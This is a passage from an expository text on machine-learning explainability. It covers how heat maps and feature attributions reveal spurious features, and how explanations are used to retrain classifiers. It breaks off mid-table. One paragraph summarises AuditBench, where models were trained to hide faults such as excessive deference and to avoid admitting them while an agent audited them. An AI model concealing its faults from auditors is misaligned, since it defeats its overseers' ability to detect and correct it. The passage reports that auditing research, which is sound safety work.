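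Choosing between two models is easier than most real diagnosis, though. The workers knew that one classifier was better and could compare the two lists of words. A loan officer usually has only one model, has no cleaned version to compare it with, and doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

The husky and wolf test, the best-known experiment of this kind, used a single model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right. The mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing which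 parts of each image had driven the prediction:

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No group answered the questions twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking a second time, though probably not all of it. The test also gave the students a lot of help. Both of the model's mistakes suggested that it was relying on snow, and nearly half the students had thought of snow before seeing the explanations. They knew about spurious features from their studies, and the researchers asked them directly how the model told the animals apart.

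*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later study that used the same type of network and similar husky and wolf images. The study measured whether explanations helped people predict the classifier's decisions, which is a stricter test of understanding than naming a feature the classifier might use. People predicted the decisions less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none.

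### How Grad-CAM works

*Grad-CAM*, the heat map method introduced earlier, uses the inside of the network. It applies to convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter has found its pattern, such as an ear. Grad-CAM first computes how much each feature map k matters for a class c:

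αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here yᶜ is the network's score for the class, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the number in row i and column j of the map, and Z is the number of cells. The derivative measures how fast the score would rise if that number rose slightly, and α is its average over the whole map. Grad-CAM then combines the maps:

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

This adds up all the feature maps, each multiplied by its α. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, because negative cells probably belong to other classes. The software stretches the resulting grid over the picture. The calculation takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, whereas LIME took about ten minutes to explain an image prediction in 2016.

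The patch-covering test described earlier only modestly supported these heat maps. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation between the test's results and the heat maps was 0.254, where 1 means the regions are ranked in the same order and 0 means there is no relation. The other methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220.

### Diagnosing networks with Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues used the method to find a fault in a network that sorted photographs into doctors and nurses. They had trained it on the top 250 image search results for each word. It did well on further images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on their test set. The heat maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. It misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the training data, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added images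 of male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

The heat maps alone could not have established this diagnosis. A highlighted face could mean that the network was using gender, age or a surgical mask. The pattern of mistakes and the counts in the training data narrowed it down to gender, and the gain after rebalancing supported that diagnosis. The researchers did this work themselves, so the case doesn't show that a doctor or nurse looking at the same heat maps would have reached the same conclusion.

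Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether lay people could tell a stronger network from a weaker one. They compared VGG-16, which scored 79.09 in average precision, with AlexNet, which scored 69.20. They used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so people had to judge the networks from the explanations alone. The 54 crowd workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the heat map with a finer picture of the important pixels, and 1.00 with the finer picture alone.

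People can evidently learn something about a model's quality from its explanations even when its answers are right. But the experiment tested only one pair of networks, and sharper or tidier pictures could have made VGG-16 look more reliable for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. As in the text experiment, the workers compared two models and did not have to find a fault in either.

### Heat maps of regions the model cannot use

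Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, even if the network uses different parts of the map differently. Suppose a feature map has two cells, top and bottom, each with the value 2. The derivative is 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom, because the network doesn't use the bottom cell. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to get a weight of 0.5, so it gives both cells a heat of 1. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell by its own derivative, gives the top cell 2 and the bottom cell 0.

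Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested whether this happens in a realistic network. They permanently cut the connections that let the bottom 24% of the image affect the output. The network still had the right class among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut. They then gave it pictures with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden part.

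Their measure divides the strength of the heat map in the hidden strip by the strength of the whole map. To get each strength, they square the values, add them up and take the square root. The figures below are percentages:

| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

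A map with the same heat everywhere would score about 49, the square root of 24%. Grad-CAM therefore put less heat on the hidden strip than a uniform map would, but it still highlighted objects there that could not have affected the answer. EigenCAM did no better than a uniform map.

Few real networks are completely cut off from a region of the image, but when an explanation highlights a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a reviewer still can't conclude that the network uses it. If the reviewer reports the label as a fault, developers may spend time correcting something the network never used. The reviewer can check by covering the label and running the network again.

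### Faults that the reviewer does not suspect

In the husky test, the explained images contained the snow that was misleading the model. People looking for an unknown fault may never see an image that shows it, or may not recognise it when they do. In two studies, Julius Adebayo and colleagues planted faults in networks to see whether explanations would reveal them.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. Shown the backgrounds without the animals, the network still gave the expected label 97% of the time. Feature attributions highlighted the background. The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers, and to rate whether they would recommend a model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).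 With three kinds of attribution, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the highlights were in the wrong place, but some recommended the model anyway.

The participants rejected other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predicted labels were wrong. One of those models had been trained on mislabelled examples. Its attributions for a mislabelled example looked much the same as those from a model trained with the correct label, so they would have been little help in finding the bad labels. The participants may have relied on the predicted labels because they could recognise dogs themselves. Reviewers of a weaker AI can often tell whether its answers are right, so they need help most with right answers that the model reached for bad reasons.

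Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, went on to test explanations on faults that the reviewer doesn't know about. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the tagged class. They classed a network as faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every added signal.

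When the image contained the tag, attributions from a faulty network highlighted it. When the tag was absent, the attributions showed nothing suspicious, so the reviewer had no clue to what was wrong. Attributions from normal networks also often highlighted the tag, even though those networks did not rely on it. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur, which has no obvious shape.

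The study then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants knew which spurious signals to look for, and the rest did not. They saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad is a feature attribution. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that someone has defined in advance, such as stripes. Influence functions list the training images that most affected the prediction. The median ratings were:

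| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who had not been told about the fault, and that only TCAV led informed participants to reject the faulty model. The median ratings are slightly more favourable: uninformed participants rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one when they saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations, but rated the two the same when they saw only predictions. However, the faulty model's lower rating was a 3, which means undecided, and a hospital that is undecided about a faulty model may still use it.

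TCAV's success also helps little in finding unknown faults, because somebody has to think of the stripes before TCAV can test for them. An expert reviewer can suggest what to look for. A radiologist who knows that one hospital stamps its X-rays, for example, could give TCAV the stamp as a concept to test, or collect stamped images and inspect their explanations. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to the study, argues that some explanation methods may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features after all, and proposes a measure for comparing how well different types of explanation do this.

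The way developers present an explanation also affects what people notice. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts that explained biased models and found that explicitly showing the size and direction of each feature's effect improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations. It also made people see slightly more bias (0.22) and trust the model slightly less (0.26). *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) studied padding that makes an explanation more persuasive without exposing the fault. Participants judged whether eight candidates would pass a law exam, with help from a model that discriminated, and the padding led to unjustified support for the model.

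### Comparing many explanations at once

Software can make faults easier to find by grouping explanations before a person looks at them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that clusters heat maps from many images. Each cluster may correspond to a different strategy that the model uses. In a well-known case, an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. A reviewer checking one horse at a time may miss this, but it is hard to overlook in a cluster of heat maps that all highlight the same corner.

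Clustering heat maps works only if the fault shows up in roughly the same place each time. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Some training images had a black circle around the edge from a microscope, and others had a ruler beside the lesion. Clustering the heat maps revealed the circle but not the ruler, which appeared in different positions. When the researchers clustered scores for the network's internal features instead, the ruler images formed a group.

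Pahde and colleagues found all the spurious features they considered, but only by using more than one method. For example, a brightness change in chest X-rays was hard to see in a map of internal concepts but easy to find by clustering explanations of the images. The researchers already knew which features to look for, so their results don't show how often someone without that knowledge would choose the right method.

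They also emphasise that an unusual cluster may reflect a rare but valid medical sign, so an expert has to judge it. Once the expert has identified a few ruler images, software can find more. It computes a direction h in the network's internal activations that separates images with rulers from those without, and ranks the other images by this score:

s = hᵀa(x)

Here a(x) is the list of activations for image x, and a high score suggests that the image contains a ruler. The expert checks the top-ranked images and corrects any wrong labels, and the software recalculates the direction. This way, the expert doesn't have to search the whole dataset by hand.

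Some faults have no specific location in an image, like the sepia tint that LIME could not express. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that attribution methods can miss a model's sensitivity to geometric transformations. A heat map of a rotated object may look sensible even if the rotation determined the model's answer.

### Inspecting the model's internal features

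Other recent methods describe what a model has learned so that a person can look for concepts that don't belong. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents a system that gives every neuron in a network a searchable representation of its meaning. An expert can then compare the model's concepts with the ones it should be using, without waiting for an image that exposes a fault.

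*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports the most direct test of whether such an inspection can find an unsuspected fault. Its researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly, so no test on similar data could have shown which of the two the classifier had learned. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations into features that are easier to interpret, and found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's decisions. A person looked at the texts that activated each feature and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promoted words associated with women. The researchers switched these off and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

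| Classifier | Matches the profession | Matches the gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In this procedure, the reviewer judges whether each feature is relevant to the task and doesn't have to guess what might be wrong with the model. Someone who had never thought of gender could still reject a feature that responds to "she". People who know the task better than the model should be good at such judgments. However, the researchers had planted the gender problem themselves, so their judgments were not a blind test. The language model was also tiny by current standards, with 70 million parameters, and the reviewer could have far more features to inspect in a larger one.

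*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) automates part of the search for faults in image models. Its method estimates how strongly each of a model's internal concepts influences a class, and how often the concept appears in images of that class from three datasets. The method flags concepts as suspicious if they influence the class strongly but rarely appear in its images. It flagged "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had also found. A person still has to interpret the concepts, and the comparison works only if the three datasets don't share the model's bias. If nearly all the wolves in those datasets stood in snow, the method would class snow as a legitimate feature.

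Researchers can test a suspected internal feature by switching it off. Chen and colleagues did this with a bird classifier that had learned to associate water birds with water. When they switched off the concepts linked to the background, accuracy on water birds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on land birds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Switching off the same number of random active concepts lowered accuracy on water birds on land to 22%, so the choice of concepts mattered. But the researchers chose the concepts by comparing images with land and water backgrounds, so they already had to suspect that the background was the problem.

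A model may still have a fault even if switching off one feature has no effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that suppressing individual features in an aircraft classifier did not change any predictions, because the evidence was spread over many features and locations. A reviewer who tested only one feature related to snow could wrongly conclude that the model does not have the fault.

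Tools that read language models' internal features have helped less than one might expect. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden faults, such as excessive deference to users, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its fault, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% with its best tool, in which another model wrote a wide range of openings for the faulty model to continue. Sparse autoencoders, which read internal features, gave little benefit.

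Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could find good evidence without helping the investigator agent. The agent sometimes hardly used the tool, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to infer a possible fault from the evidence. Human experts may do better, but the participants who noticed misplaced highlights and still recommended the model had a similar problem.

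## Retraining a model on corrected explanations

Finding a bad reason doesn't stop the model from using it. Correcting the model's answers may not help either, because a bad reason often leads to a right answer. If a classifier labels a message "atheist" because it contains the word "Posting", and the message did come from the atheist group, the label needs no correction. The reviewer has to correct the reason by marking the wrong parts of the explanation. Developers then need a way to use those marks to change the model.

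### Deleting features

The simplest way to retrain the model is to delete the marked features and train again. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with the religion classifier that had done poorly on new web pages. Crowd workers saw ten messages, each with the ten words LIME had picked as most influential, and marked words the classifier should not use. The workers were not machine learning experts and did not know the web pages existed.

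Ten workers each corrected the original classifier, producing ten new classifiers. Five workers then corrected each of those, giving 50, and a final round gave 250. A worker took 3.6 minutes per round on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the improvement on the web pages as large, but show it only in a graph, without stating the final accuracy. Accuracy rose more when submodular pick chose the messages than when they were chosen at random.

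Workers deleted an average of 200 words for each final classifier when submodular pick chose the messages they saw, compared with 157 when the messages were random. Of the 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. This suggests that people with ordinary knowledge of a subject can agree on which words are irrelevant to it.

Repeating the correction matters because a retrained classifier may start to rely on a different irrelevant feature. Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that even without the message headers, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often. Workers in a later round can catch such names because they see the retrained classifier's explanations.

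Deletion works for words like "Posting", which are irrelevant in every message. A loan officer who thinks two defaults counted for too much in one case would not want the bank to delete defaults from the model. The same pixel may show snow in one photograph and a paw in the next, so developers can't delete it either.

### Adding counterexamples

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, keep the feature and change the training data. Their method, CAIPI, extends active learning, in which software chooses the cases that a person labels next. It works as follows:

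1. Train a model on the labelled cases.
2. Choose an unlabelled case, typically one about which the model is uncertain.
3. Predict its label.
4. Explain the prediction, for example with LIME.
5. Show the case, prediction and explanation to the reviewer, who corrects the label or marks irrelevant parts of the explanation.
6. For each marked part, make c copies of the case with the same label but something else in place of that part.
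7. Add the case and its copies to the labelled data.
8. Train the model again, and return to step 2 until the model is good enough or the reviewer's time runs out.

Suppose the message is "Posting again: there is no evidence for any god". The model correctly predicts "atheist", and LIME lists "Posting", "evidence" and "god" as the reasons. The reviewer marks "Posting" as irrelevant. If c is 3, the software adds three copies that begin "Thursday again", "Garden again" and "Reply again", all labelled "atheist". Only one of the four versions now contains "Posting", so the word is less useful for predicting the label.

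In a linear classifier, changing a feature's value changes the score by the feature's weight times the size of the change. If copies of a message that differ only in that feature must all get the same score, the weight has to be zero. Training on real data imposes this constraint only loosely. Three copies of one message have little effect if hundreds of other atheist messages contain "Posting". The copies also don't include a Christian message with the word in it, so "Posting" remains a strong sign of atheism wherever it appears.

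Teso and Kersting distinguish three cases:

- **The prediction and the explanation are both right.** The reviewer does nothing.
- **The prediction is wrong.** The reviewer supplies the right label. Teso and Kersting assume that the explanation must be wrong too, but do not ask for a correction.
- **The prediction is right but the explanation is wrong.** The reviewer marks the irrelevant parts, and the software makes counterexamples.

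This leaves out some of what a reviewer may know. The loan officer in the opening example disagreed with a refusal because the model gave the defaults too much weight and had no information about the applicant's illness. CAIPI would use the officer's corrected label but not these reasons. Even if the prediction had been right, the officer could only have marked the defaults as irrelevant, which they aren't, and could not have added the illness.

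To test the counterexamples, Teso and Kersting added a grey patch to a corner of every picture in Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The patch's shade indicated the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained on the altered training pictures classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one counterexample for each training picture, a copy with a random shade in the patch, raised accuracy to 82%. With more copies, accuracy exceeded the 85% achieved by a rival method that penalises the network during training. But the experiment corrected every training picture instead of choosing which ones to correct, so it doesn't show how many corrections a reviewer would have to make.

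Another experiment used tiny coloured images that fitted two rules equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row, so no set of labels could show which rule was right. Corrections steered one type of classifier towards whichever rule the researchers chose, but had little effect on another type, which was less suited to rules that use only a few features. On the religion messages, corrections steadily improved the explanations. However, software had chosen which words counted as relevant, using a statistical method that selected about a fifth of them.

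Teso and Kersting also asked 17 students to watch a classifier learn a simple rule in three sessions, with identical predictions in each. Six students believed it had learned the right rule when they saw no explanations, eleven when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels, and two when the explanations did not. So students noticed bad reasons behind right answers, at least in images of nine pixels.

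### Penalising reliance on marked features

A different approach leaves the training data alone and changes what training rewards. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a network to minimise this loss:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. yₙₖ is 1 if case n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to that class. The second term contains the reviewer's corrections. Aₙ_d is 1 if the reviewer marked feature d as irrelevant in case n and 0 otherwise. The derivative, called an input gradient, measures how much the network's output would change if that feature changed slightly. The term therefore grows when the output is sensitive to a marked feature, and unmarked features do not add to it. The third term keeps the network's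 weights θ small, a common precaution against overfitting.

For example, a logistic regression model might predict whether an applicant "repays" or "defaults", with probability p of default. If the postcode has weight w, the derivative for the postcode is (1 − 2p)w. For an applicant with p = 0.9 and w = 2, the derivative is −1.6 and its square is 2.56. If training reduces w to 1 and p to 0.8, the square falls to 0.36. An applicant with p = 0.5 adds nothing to the penalty, whatever the weight, so in this model the corrections work mainly through confident predictions.

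Because A has an entry for each feature in each case, a reviewer can mark a pixel as background in one picture and leave it unmarked in the next. The penalty is also softer than deleting the marked features, which Ross and colleagues prefer because people's marks may be imprecise. They penalise irrelevant features instead of rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient of a relevant feature should be.

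The developer has to set λ₁, the strength of the penalty, usually by picking the value that gives the best accuracy on held-back data. That fails if those data contain the same spurious feature. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. A value ten times too high or too low made little difference, but with a far higher value, the network did no better than guessing.

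They tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner, a design that Teso and Kersting later copied. A network trained on digits without patches classified 96% of the test digits correctly. A network trained on digits with patches reached 99.6% in training, where the shade of the patch matched the digit, but only 55% in the test, where the shade was random. Marking the patches as irrelevant during training brought test accuracy back to the level achieved without patches. In a second test, they added measurements of iris flowers to data on breast tumours, so that either could predict the label. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower data from the test. When they marked the flower data as irrelevant during training, accuracy was almost the same with and without it.

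Ross and colleagues also used the coloured images with two rules, and made a network switch rules by marking about 1,000 of the images, or 5%. Marking 50 was enough if every training batch included some of them, which is a realistic amount of work for a reviewer. But marking the pixels for the easier rule could lower accuracy when there were few training images, because the other rule was harder to learn.

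Some corrections can't be made by marking features as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues cite a model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because hospitals had given asthmatic patients better care. Marking asthma as irrelevant would make the model ignore it, but a doctor knows that asthma raises the risk. For future work, they suggest letting experts specify whether a feature should raise or lower the model's prediction.

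### Comparing the methods

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods on digits and clothing with added patches, and on photographs of skin, some of which contain coloured patches of their own. Four methods penalise marked regions, using different explanations to measure how much the network relies on them. One of these, RBR, comes from *Right for Better Reasons*, which objects that input gradients only approximate the boundary between a model's decisions. The table gives accuracy on test images:

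| Method | What it does | Digits | Clothing | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training without patches | – | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| No correction | – | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| RRR | Penalises input gradients (Ross and colleagues) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| RRR-G | Penalises Grad-CAM heat | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| RBR | Penalises influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | Penalises contextual decomposition scores | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
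| HINT | Rewards Grad-CAM heat in the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| CE | Adds counterexamples (CAIPI) | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

Every method worked on the digits. On the clothing, RRR, RBR and counterexamples recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but the reward recovered none. The skin photographs were the only images whose spurious features the researchers had not added. No method improved accuracy on them, and RBR lowered it by eight percentage points.

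The methods also differ in how much work they need from the reviewer. RRR needed a few dozen marked images to overcome the patches, while counterexamples needed many more. Friedrich and colleagues tried starting the corrections after 50 passes of ordinary training, when the network already relied on the patches. The network recovered with every method except CDEP and RBR. A bank that discovers a fault in an existing model may therefore be able to correct it without training a new one.

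A more realistic test comes from Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*. They trained a network to label people in photographs as male or female, and corrected it with CAIPI, the RRR penalty, or both. They marked everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant. In each round they corrected five photographs, which were either ones the network was uncertain about or ones it had classified correctly with over 90% confidence. The table shows some of their results, all with Grad-CAM for the corrected networks:

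| Correction | Accuracy | Share of background highlighted | Share of errors that concerned women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.58% | 31% | 53.8% |
| CAIPI, uncertain photographs, 1 copy | 75.42% | 22% | 52.8% |
| CAIPI, confident photographs, 5 copies | 66.10% | 18% | 52.0% |
| RRR, confident photographs | 71.12% | 20% | 52.6% |
| Both, confident photographs, 1 copy | 73.32% | 19% | 52.9% |

All these corrections turned the network's attention away from the background, but most lowered its accuracy. Satriani and colleagues take the small accuracy gain in the second row as a sign that CAIPI can improve both, but that gain may come from a single photograph. Their training, validation and test sets add up to 1,712 of the 1,830 photographs, which leaves 118 unaccounted for. All seven accuracy figures for the uncorrected network and CAIPI match whole numbers out of 118, and 75.42% would be 89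 correct instead of 88.

The evidence that corrections reduced gender bias is also weak. With five copies of confident photographs, errors were more evenly divided between women and men, but both were misclassified more often. According to the table, the network misclassified about 13.7 women and 11.7 men per 100 photographs before the correction, and 17.6 women and 16.3 men after it. The outlines also included people's clothes, so the feedback did nothing to stop the network from relying on stereotypes about clothing.

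Correcting explanations for photographs the network was confident about usually improved its focus more than correcting those for photographs it was uncertain about. This makes sense because a model that relies on a spurious feature is often confident and right. Active learning, which selects uncertain cases, may therefore miss those where correcting the explanation would help most. With CAIPI, however, correcting explanations for the uncertain photographs gave better accuracy.

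### Judging altered images

Marking regions of an image can't correct a fault that isn't tied to a region. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* gives an example from chemical safety testing, where a network classifies follicles in rat ovaries as "primordial" or "growing". The two types differ in the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so a network can do well by judging size. A heat map of a follicle looks sensible whether the network is using the cell layers or the size.

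In the paper's method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, the reviewer judges an altered image instead of a heat map. Software alters an image until the network classifies it differently, and the reviewer says whether the real class has changed too. If a small growing follicle appears in place of a large one and the network now classifies it as "primordial", the reviewer can see from the layers of cells that it is still growing. The software adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, "growing", and retrains the network. The reviewer never has to name the fault. The new images also add examples of small growing follicles, which appeared in only 117 of the 1,507 original follicle images.

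Average accuracy across four groups (large and small follicles of each type) rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. The best rival method, which was also given each image's group, reached 79.8%. On slides of possible cancer cells, the method reached 78.7%, below the same rival's 81.3%. The results depended heavily on the image generator used to alter the images. On simple pictures of squares, accuracy was 94.5% with the best generator but stayed at its original 51.1% with two older ones.

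A network trained on less biased data usually gave the feedback in place of a human reviewer. In one experiment, also on squares, a person gave the feedback, and the retrained network improved. When a program accepted or rejected images at random, the retrained network's performance fell to the level of guessing, so the added images alone did not cause the improvement.

### What theory guarantees

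None of these methods has a guarantee about how many corrections it needs. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) proves such a guarantee for a more restricted kind of correction. The model justifies each prediction by naming an earlier case that it treats as similar. If the prediction is wrong, a teacher gives the right label and one feature that distinguishes the new case from the earlier one.

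Suppose the learner knows only that a horse is a mammal. It sees a seahorse and predicts "mammal, like the horse". The teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish and that it lives in water. The learner creates a rule that anything that lives in water is a fish, like the seahorse. It then sees a dolphin and uses the rule to predict "fish". The teacher replies that the dolphin is a mammal and that it produces milk. The learner narrows the rule to animals that live in water and do not produce milk. The next dolphin does not fit the rule, so the learner correctly returns to its default answer, "mammal".

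The guarantee assumes that all cases fall into m groups, such as land mammals or bony fish, and that every case in a group has the same label. It also assumes that, for any two groups with different labels, at least one feature separates them. The teacher has to supply a feature that is true of every case in the new case's group and false of every case in the group containing the case the learner named. For example, "lives in water" only has to separate the seahorse's group from the horse's, not all fish from all mammals.

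Under these conditions, the learner makes at most m² mistakes. Each mistake either adds one condition to an existing rule or starts a new rule with one condition. There is at most one rule per group, so there are at most m rules. Each condition added to an existing rule excludes at least one whole group that the rule had wrongly covered, so no rule has more than m conditions. With ten groups, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes, however many cases it sees and in whatever order. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that in the worst case the learner makes at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 mistakes, which is 36 for ten groups.

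The maximum number of mistakes doesn't depend on how many features are available, so the teacher can choose distinguishing features from an enormous vocabulary. In a demonstration with 101 animals, seven classes and 21 features, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. Software picked the distinguishing features at random from those that separated the two animals being compared.

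*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives an example of how much feature feedback can add to labels. Each case is an endless list of zeros and ones, and its label is the digit at the same unknown position. A learner given only labels can keep making mistakes forever, but with feature feedback it makes only one mistake, because the teacher's first correction identifies the position.

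In that example, the teacher gave the learner the answer. A reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) objected that the whole approach seems to shift the effort of building the model to the user. Someone who knows the task better than the AI may be able to do that work, but the bounds count only the learner's mistakes, not this effort.

A learner can make many more mistakes when some of the teacher's corrections are wrong. If a perfect teacher would allow at most d mistakes and the real teacher errs in k rounds, Bar Oz and colleagues prove a bound of (k + 1)d + k. Their learner starts over whenever it has made more than d mistakes, since this proves that the teacher erred at least once. With d = 10 and five teacher errors, the bound is 65 instead of 10. They also show that for some problems no learner can do much better. Teacher errors do less harm when learning with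 groups. Sabato (2022) reports robust algorithms for that setting in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, and Bar Oz and colleagues report that each teacher error then adds a number of mistakes proportional to m rather than m².

The theory fits some tasks much better than others. Two loan applicants with identical files may have different outcomes, so no way of grouping applicants by their files gives every group a single label. Correcting a neural network also changes weights that affect many other predictions, rather than adding one condition to one rule, and the result may not be the change the reviewer wanted.

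### Replacing one bad reason with another

Penalizing a model for one bad reason doesn't lead it to a good one. Ross and colleagues showed this with a technique that needs no reviewer. They trained a network, marked the features it relied on most, trained another to avoid them, and repeated the process. The resulting models were often about equally accurate for different reasons, and an expert could then choose among them. On the digits, the second network stopped relying on the patches. But by the last round, when many other pixels had been marked, the networks had begun to use the patches again in some cases.

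Friedrich and colleagues saw something similar in the skin photographs. After they penalised the coloured patches, the heat maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a spurious feature they had not known about. They count this as a benefit because a reviewer can correct the corners next, but that only happens if somebody looks at the explanations again after retraining. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that people must know about a spurious feature before they can mitigate it.

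Researchers disagree about whether reviewers should mark the right reasons rather than the wrong ones. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that giving the right reason is much easier than listing every way a model might go wrong. Friedrich and colleagues think the wrong reason is usually easier to state, because most of an image is irrelevant. Both can be true, because a reviewer can quickly reject a patch that the explanation has just highlighted but can't reject faults that have not appeared yet. A model rewarded for using the right region can still use the patch as well. Friedrich and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of feedback. When spurious features are already known, *Machine Learning from Explanations* recommends removing them from the data as a simpler and more effective solution than a penalty.

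### Correcting the explanation but not the model

Methods that penalise an explanation can improve the explanation more than the model. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly three kinds of explanation highlighted the patches in the clothing pictures, where lower scores are better:

| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| RRR (penalises input gradients) | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
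| RRR-G (penalises Grad-CAM) | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| Counterexamples | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

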